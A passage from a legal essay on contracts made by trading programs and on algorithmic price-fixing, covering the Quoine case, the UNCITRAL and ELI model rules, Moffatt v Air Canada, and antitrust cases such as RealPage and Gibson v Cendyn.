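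The Singapore Court of Appeal quotes two legal scholars, Low and Mik, who objected that it is unrealistic to credit a programmer with knowledge of a future mistake. The majority answered that he need only foresee the kind of mistake, not the particular one. But they described the test for this knowledge in two ways that could lead to different results. In one version, the programmer must know, or have reason to know, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer. In the other, it is enough that he thought a mistake might occur and designed the program to exploit it. A programmer who set an absurd price mainly to catch other people's typing errors, but thought an eccentric might accept it too, would meet the second test but might not meet the first. Boonen met neither, because he had not been trying to exploit anybody.

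### What any trader would have seen

The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, agreed that the programs had made contracts and that the mistake was not strictly about their terms, but he would still have allowed Quoine to cancel the contracts. In his view, a court should ask what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. Such a trader could only have concluded that something had gone badly wrong, and Boonen's email showed that he had reached the same conclusion.

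Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords". He thought the majority's approach left out the evidence that normally matters most. If a seller quotes a price per pound when he means per piece, a buyer who knows the market can recognise the mistake from the price. Under the majority's test, market conditions on the night of the trades hardly mattered, because the question was what Boonen had been thinking when he wrote the program long before. Mance also didn't think the answer should depend on Quoine's carelessness, since a mouse eating through a cable might have caused the same breakdown.

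The majority replied that the firms had chosen to trade without knowing whether a contract would result or on what terms, and had not reserved a right to review the trades. In its view, imagining them meeting on a trading floor would give them a final chance to review that they had given up. Mance answered that careful parties could also protect themselves in advance against misrepresentation or duress, yet the law helps them even when they have not.

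Mance's test gives a fairer result when a price is 250 times too high. It would be harder to apply to a price double the usual one in a turbulent market, where reasonable traders might disagree about whether anything had gone wrong. Programs also trade quickly. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had used nine other exchanges to sell almost a third of the bitcoin it had gained. Mance would protect an innocent buyer of that bitcoin, so whether a firm can undo a mistake may depend on how fast the other side's program resells.

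### Programs whose rules nobody wrote

B2C2's program always gave the same output for the same input, and it did what a person had decided it should do. The Singapore Court of Appeal treated these two properties as the same, but a program can have either without the other. A learned policy can be deterministic even though nobody chose its rule, and Oesterheld had a reason for writing a program that sometimes cooperates at random. The majority's reasoning depends on the second property, because one can infer someone's reasons from an offer only if someone had reasons for it.

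Suppose B2C2's program had instead learned from its own profits. It might find that extreme offers occasionally attract a buyer when a market has nearly emptied, and start making more of them whenever orders run low. The program would then be profiting from other firms' breakdowns, although nobody at B2C2 had planned or noticed this. Asking Boonen why he had chosen a price of 10 bitcoin would be useless, because he would not have chosen it. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind counts when nobody is involved at the time a contract is made.

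Part of the majority's approach would still work. Staff who saw where the profits were coming from and let the program continue would have the relevant knowledge. A court might also hold that a firm should find out how its program makes money, and treat the firm as knowing what a reasonable check would have revealed. But on the majority's view of fairness, Quoine would still have to show that B2C2 had behaved unconscionably, and merely failing to check might not count. Mance's test does not depend on a programmer, so it applies to a learned policy as easily as to a fixed program.

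### Who bears the unexpected

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which has legal force only where a state enacts it. The model law covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems. Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid solely because no person reviewed the system's actions.

Article 7 determines who a system's action is attributed to. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. This means no one has to look for the programmer, who may work for another company and have no interest in the contract. Other legal rules determine the consequences of that attribution.

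States can also choose to enact Article 8, which protects the user in some cases. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other side cannot rely on a system's action if both of these conditions hold:

- The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other side knew, or could reasonably have known, that the user did not expect it.

If the exchange's orders counted as the customers' own, the first condition would probably hold for the trades at 10 bitcoin. The second depends on the time at which the other side's knowledge counts. Nobody at B2C2 knew of the trades when they happened, but Boonen had sent his email by the time B2C2 tried to keep the bitcoin. Article 8 does not specify a time, so the two sides in the Singapore case could have repeated much of their disagreement under it.

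Consumers may need more protection than firms. The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises rules that the Institute, which proposes legal reforms, published in May 2025 for digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. Under Article 6, suppliers must let the consumer confirm or object to what the assistant is about to do, or opt out of using it. Article 22 limits the consumer's responsibility if the assistant departs from what one could reasonably expect of it. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, worried that this would be unfair to traders, who have no control over a customer's assistant. She also doubted the Institute's claim that the rules treat assistants as tools, because some of the rules resemble the law on human agents.

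These rules are proposals too. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, finds that existing EU consumer law gives little specific guidance on whether the consumer, the assistant's supplier or the trader should bear the cost of an unexpected purchase. The law also requires consumers to acknowledge explicitly that their order obliges them to pay, usually by pressing a button. Busch considers it unclear whether an assistant can do this for them, and some assistants exchange data directly with the shop's computer, so there is no button to press.

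Businesses can settle such questions by contract, without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers terms they could adopt. The terms make the user of a system responsible for what the system does, and give the parties three ways to define an unexpected outcome. The text is a working draft dated 28 May 2026, which the European Law Institute has not approved.

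Suppose a café's purchasing program orders 500 kilos of coffee instead of the usual 50. The order could be unexpected because it exceeds a limit in the supply contract, because it was not reasonable to expect, or because it departs from the limits or objectives the café gave the program. If the program has learned to stock up before prices rise, and the café instructed it only to keep costs down, the order may be unexpected under the second definition but not the third.

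The draft also offers four options for what happens next. The table applies them to the café.

| Option | The order was unexpected | The café says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | The café is not bound | It is not bound |
| **B** | The café can object promptly, and the two parties may agree to release it | It is bound |
| **C** | The café is not bound, but must promptly reject or accept the order | The term does not specify |
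| **D** | The café is not bound if it promptly rejects the order | It is bound |

Option C lets the café wait briefly to see how the price of coffee moves, then keep the order if the price rises and reject it if it falls, while the supplier has to stand ready either way. Option D only partly solves this problem. It also treats silence as acceptance, which would meet the conditions for tacit consent only if someone at the café knew about the order and had time to object.

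### A chatbot's wrong answer

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. The airline's policy, set out on another page of its website, did not allow this, and Air Canada refused his claim. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. A tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that the man had no reason to trust one part of it less than another.

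This supports the view of proxy speech that an institution can answer for what its chatbot tells people if it invites them to rely on it. The tribunal ordered compensation because the airline had failed to take reasonable care that the information was accurate, and the man had relied on it. It did not find that the chatbot had made a contract to reduce the fare. His claim was therefore closer to Scanlon's principle of loss prevention than to a broken promise. If the chatbot had offered him a specific ticket at a set price and he had paid, he would have had a stronger case that the airline had to honour the offer.

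A legislature could make a program a party in its own right, as the law does with companies. The program's lack of understanding would not be a decisive obstacle, since a company has no mind apart from those of the people who work for it. But a company usually has money to pay its debts. If the chatbot alone had been responsible for its answer, the passenger would have had a claim against a program that owned nothing.

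### Whether this is an answer about machines

Contract law can treat what two programs did as an agreement that binds the people or firms who used them. The same rules would apply to a simple trading script, a language model and a machine that understood contracts as well as any lawyer, so a contract made through a program's behaviour is not evidence that the program agreed to it or understood it.

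The case may not even show that people can agree without understanding. B2C2 and the exchange's customers had accepted terms under which their programs would trade for them, much as two people might agree to settle a dispute by tossing a coin. The coin determines what one will owe the other, but nobody thinks it is a party to their agreement. On this view, people who understood the real agreement made it before any trading began, and the programs only filled in the details.

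That explanation would not cover two purchasing agents that found each other online and made a deal for firms that had never heard of each other. The firms would have no earlier agreement and no common knowledge, so on Gilbert's account they could not have made a joint commitment. Under the objective theory they could still have a contract, because each firm had sent out a program whose offers others could reasonably take seriously. In such a case the law does reject the sceptic's first requirement, at least for contracts, since no person needs to understand the particular deal or know who else is in it. The sceptic can reply that the firms have only a legal obligation, which courts impose because trade would be difficult without it, and that calling this an agreement is a convenient fiction.

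It is harder for courts to set the machine's mind aside when the law asks what a party knew. The trial judge in the Quoine case expected that the law would have to develop, particularly for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". A trading program might store a correct, well-supported estimate that 95% of those who accept a certain offer are doing so by mistake, and make the offer anyway. A firm normally has to answer for what its human trader noticed. To treat the program's estimate in the same way, a court would have to decide whether a stored figure can count as knowledge. If the court instead asked only what people at the firm knew, the firm could keep gains that it would have had to return if a human trader had noticed the mistakes.

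## Competition law: when parallel pricing by algorithms counts as agreement

Customers sued four of the nine petrol stations on Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, over prices that averaged 56 cents a gallon more than on nearby Cape Cod. The customers had no direct evidence that the owners had agreed on anything. Each station could read the others' signs and respond quickly. In 2011 a federal appeals court accepted the stations' argument that they could not be expected to stop posting their prices.

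In competition law the agreement itself is the offence, whereas a court in a contract case usually finds an agreement in order to protect someone who relied on it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits a "contract, combination … or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox* (Chen, 2026) notes that both systems allow a firm to watch its rivals and match their prices. Courts have therefore had to decide when wordless conduct becomes an agreement, even though customers may pay the same either way.

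### Why firms may follow a rival's price

The US Supreme Court has said that an unlawful agreement can be "tacit or express", but also that rivals don't break the law merely by recognising their shared interest and keeping prices high, which economists call tacit collusion. Sethi points out in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that these positions are hard to reconcile. Courts define an agreement as a "meeting of minds" or a conscious commitment to a common scheme, and the station owners may well have understood one another.

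Richard Posner, later a federal judge, compared tacit collusion to an advertisement offering $10 for the return of a lost dog. Whoever returns the dog accepts the offer without saying so, and a seller who follows a rival's price increase arguably does the same. The law professor Donald Turner agreed that actions can express agreement, but he doubted that a court could do anything useful about tacit collusion, because a sensible seller with few rivals has to consider how they will react to its price. If one of 100 equal sellers cuts its price and doubles its sales, it takes only 1/99 of each rival's business. If there are three sellers, it takes half of each rival's business, and they are bound to respond.

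Turner's point is clearer if we ask how a station could have refused the alleged agreement. It could have kept its old price when another station raised its own. But if the owner expected the other station to then lower its price again, he would have earned more by matching the increase, whether or not anyone had invited him to. A court that ordered him to refuse would have to forbid him to consider his rivals when setting his price, or set the price itself.

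### What turns matching into agreement

American courts therefore look for "plus factors", evidence of coordination beyond the matching itself. Examples include private talks between competitors, exchanges of confidential information, and actions that would make no sense for a firm acting alone. Firms can match each other without coordinating. In a 1954 Supreme Court case, several film distributors had refused to let a suburban cinema show new releases, but each would have earned more from downtown cinemas whatever the others did.

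*United States v. Foley* (1979) began with a private dinner for estate agents in Washington. The host announced that he was raising his commission from 6% to 7% and did not care what the others did. Several of them followed. Nobody made explicit promises, but only competitors heard the announcement, so it did not benefit customers. A guest could have refused by keeping his commission at 6%. More importantly, the host could have run his business sensibly without making the announcement, whereas a petrol station can hardly avoid showing its prices.

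In the early 1990s, American airlines posted fares in a shared database before anyone could buy tickets at those prices. If rivals did not match a proposed increase, the airline postponed it. The airlines also linked proposals on different routes using codes that rivals could interpret but passengers could not. This was close to explicit negotiation, because an airline could accept a proposal by matching it or refuse by leaving its own fares unchanged as the date approached. A settlement in 1994 stopped most of these advance announcements.

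The European threshold is lower because the law also covers concerted practices, in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition, but stop short of an agreement. The firms must still have some contact, directly or through someone else. In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered a booking system whose operator had sent travel agencies a message saying that it would cap online discounts at 3%. Agencies could still offer more, but only by taking extra technical steps. The court held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined in unless it publicly distanced itself, reported the matter to the authorities or produced other evidence, such as a record of consistently giving larger discounts.

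An agency that disliked the cap therefore could not stay silent and go along with it. This rule resembles Simmons's account of silence as consent, since the agency had to know of the message and have a way to object. The court did not treat sending the message as enough to prove that an agency had read it.

### Programs that carry out a human cartel

In *United States v. Topkins* (2015), David Topkins pleaded guilty to fixing the prices of posters on Amazon's marketplace. He and other sellers had agreed to coordinate their prices, and a pricing algorithm carried out their agreement, as the Southampton programs carried out their designers' plan. Any of the sellers could have turned down the proposal and priced independently. The main difficulty with such cases is finding evidence, because the cartel's members may need to meet only once.

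### Rivals that use one supplier's program

When competing firms all deal with the same supplier, lawyers compare the arrangement to a wheel. The supplier is the hub, its dealings with each firm are the spokes, and an agreement among the firms is the rim. The rim matters because American courts condemn price-fixing between competitors without examining its effects, under the per se rule, but judge an ordinary contract with a supplier by its effects on the market.

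The Supreme Court found a rim, an agreement among the distributors themselves, in *Interstate Circuit* (1939). A Texas cinema chain had written to film distributors, demanding that they make competing cinemas charge more for tickets. The letter named all the recipients, so each distributor knew that the others had received the same demand. The court held that joining the scheme, knowing that it called for joint action, was enough for an agreement. The list of names gave the distributors something close to common knowledge of the demand, and each could have rejected the terms.

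Competitors who buy the same pricing software may have no such letter. The Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025) concerned hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that licensed GuestRev, a program that recommended room prices at least once a day. Its supplier, Cendyn, advertised that hotels accepted 90% of its recommendations. The hotels had adopted the program at different times over about ten years. The guests who sued did not claim that GuestRev used one hotel's confidential data to advise another.

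The guests claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow GuestRev. The trial court found too little in the complaint to support this, and the guests abandoned the claim on appeal, arguing only that the separate licences had together raised prices. The Ninth Circuit accepted that each licence was an agreement, but held that the licences did not restrain competition for hotel rooms.

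The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether the hotels had agreed with one another, but it said that an agreement among them to follow a third party's recommendations would undoubtedly be illegal. Sethi therefore goes too far in reading the judgment as a ruling that competitors who subscribe to the same pricing service are only acting in parallel. The American Antitrust Institute urged a larger panel of the court to rehear the case (*AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, 2025). The Supreme Court later declined to review it.

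A hotel could cancel its Cendyn licence, or have someone with the right permissions override a particular recommendation, but neither would show that it was refusing an agreement with the other hotels. Useful evidence of such an agreement would be that a hotel followed GuestRev's prices only because it expected its competitors to follow them. If it would have used the program anyway, its only agreement was with Cendyn.

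The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which supplies pricing software to landlords, involved stronger pressure to comply. According to Sethi, the department alleged that anyone who rejected a recommended rent had to give a business reason, which a RealPage pricing adviser reviewed. Advisers held "accountability" conversations with landlords and might take a refusal to regional management. More than 85% of the rents landlords chose were allegedly within 5% of the recommendation.

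If these allegations are true, a landlord who refused had to justify itself to a company that was also advising its competitors. This resembles Gilbert's joint commitment, in which each party can rebuke the other for failing to conform, much more than matching prices does. But it was RealPage that rebuked the landlords, and they might have tolerated this as they would from any pushy supplier. It would be better evidence of a rim if landlords had asked RealPage to make their competitors conform.

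RealPage settled with the department in November 2025. It must use only rental data that are at least 12 months old, must not report rents for areas smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, RealPage may still train its model on combined data from competing landlords if the data meet similar limits. The settlement changes what the software can do but leaves open whether the landlords' conduct counted as agreement, and the department's case against them continued.

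### When using a shared program could be a crime

In *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech he gave as head of the department's criminal antitrust enforcement, Glad said that these cases depend on the rim, meaning the agreement among the competitors themselves. DLA Piper's *Old Crime, New Code* (2026) dates the speech to 14 May 2026. Glad contrasted the Las Vegas case with *Duffy v. Yardi Systems*, in which a Seattle court decided in December 2024 that a price-fixing claim over landlords' use of software could go ahead under the per se rule. He said that criminal charges were possible if competitors understood that the software would use their confidential data to set one another's prices, and took part on that understanding.

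The hub could be a large language model. Glad noted that most AI providers' published terms let them train their models on what users type. He suggested that if competitors knew this and each supplied confidential data, the model could connect them. He said he was not announcing a theory for future prosecutions. For him, intent "travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system". On this view, a manager who pastes her costs into a chatbot without realising that a competitor's answers may depend on them has not agreed to anything.

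A firm could refuse this kind of agreement by withholding its confidential data or choosing a program that keeps each customer's data separate. Rejecting some of the recommendations might not be enough. Mondaq's *Collusion by Code* reports that the department said in March 2025, in a case about health insurers, that the per se rule can apply to competitors' joint use of a pricing algorithm even if they "do not always use the algorithm in the same way". That makes sense if the competitors agreed to start from the same price, since a cartel is still illegal when its members sometimes cheat.

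New York is one of two states that have gone further than the federal rules. Its October 2025 law prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that combines data from several landlords. Tenants therefore do not need evidence of a separate understanding between the landlords. RealPage challenged the law in court and, according to Sethi, argues that it could even apply to setting prices in Microsoft Excel.

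California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to all industries. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and it prohibits anyone who uses or distributes such an algorithm from coercing others into adopting its prices. It also makes cases easier to bring, because a complaint need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. The law does not make every shared pricing algorithm illegal, so a court may still have to decide whether there was a conspiracy.

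### Separate programs that learn to keep prices high

No court appears to have found an agreement between separate programs that learned by themselves to keep prices high. Sethi describes the legal arguments about such programs as "only anticipatory".

The Federal Trade Commission's case against Amazon comes fairly close, although Amazon's staff designed the strategy. The commission alleges that a program called Project Nessie predicted whether other online shops would follow a price increase, raised Amazon's prices where they probably would, and reversed the increase if they did not. In 2024, a federal court let the claim proceed under a law other than the Sherman Act, as a claim about Amazon's conduct alone. A competitor could refuse this invitation to raise prices by leaving its own unchanged, but one whose program automatically matched Amazon's prices would accept every time, without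 anyone there having considered it.

A firm whose program has learned to keep prices high may not know it has anything to refuse. Once its managers find out, they can retrain the program or leave it running. The judges in Quoine would have held it against a trader if he had knowingly left a program running to profit from other people's mistakes. Under section 1, however, the managers' knowledge alone would not amount to an agreement with a competitor, since the petrol station owners also knew they were following one another and had still made no agreement.

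### Counting the program as the agreement

Sethi would change this by treating tacit collusion through algorithms as an unlawful tacit agreement. On his account, courts tolerate ordinary tacit collusion because they cannot identify it reliably from prices and cannot order a sensible remedy. Both tasks are easier when a program sets the prices. An expert can read the rules of a fixed program, or run a copy of a learned policy in a simulated market, cut a rival's price and see whether the policy punishes the cut. A court could then order the firm to change the program without setting any prices itself. For a learned policy, this might mean limiting its memory or penalising collusion during training.

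Sethi concludes that using a program that rewards high prices and punishes price cuts is an avoidable act, like the announcement at dinner. He denies that an agreement requires a joint decision, confidential information or a shared intention. He also cites David Fisher of the American Antitrust Institute, who asks why courts could not order competitors to stop using a shared program that helps them keep prices high.

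Fisher's suggestion lets firms refuse clearly by leaving the shared service. Under Sethi's, a firm could test a program and reject it if it punished price cuts, but the firm would then be refusing a product, not an arrangement with a competitor. Its program might fail the test even if its only competitor charged a fixed price and ignored everyone else. It would be odd to say that the two firms had agreed, although the program might still be worth banning.

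Simple pricing rules are harder to judge than Sethi suggests. In one of his examples, two Amazon booksellers used programs to price the same biology book. One charged 1.27059 times the other's price, and the other charged 0.99830 times the first's. Each pair of adjustments raised the price by about 27%, until the book cost more than $23 million. The sellers had plainly not agreed on that price. Sethi calls charging 0.998 times a rival's price an unambiguous example of an interdependent strategy. Yet a seller who uses that rule is always trying to undercut its rival, which is what competition is supposed to encourage. Sethi could answer that a seller gains little by cutting its price if a rival will instantly undercut it. How much the seller gains depends on how quickly the rival's program responds and how many customers buy in the meantime.

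His test for learned policies would also miss high prices that come from mistakes in learning rather than from punishment, even though customers would pay just as much. Some critics attribute Calvano and colleagues' results to such mistakes.

### Judging the system instead

Chen argues that lawyers have focused too much on whether algorithms behave like human conspirators. In her view, pricing algorithms are neither simple tools that carry out people's decisions nor true agents that respond to incentives, and they can reduce competition in ways that hardly resemble collusion. She proposes that regulators examine how far a program commits a firm to a fixed pattern of responses, what data it uses, and whether one company supplies programs to several competitors. Regulators could then restrict the data or the design, and competition law would still have a role.

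Under rules of this kind, a firm complies by keeping its program within the limits, whether or not it has agreed anything with its competitors. The rules could therefore cover programs that learn to charge high prices by mistake, as well as those that punish price cuts. The RealPage settlement already works largely this way, although the lawsuit behind it was about coordination between landlords.

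Someone still has to choose the limits, and a limit that prevents high prices in one market may stop a useful program in another. A reseller that needs current prices to compete with a dominant shop would do badly with only year-old data. Such rules also don't distinguish firms that conspire from firms that make mistakes. Topkins committed a crime by agreeing with other sellers to fix prices, whereas a landlord whose software accidentally used 11-month-old rents would only have broken a rule about data.
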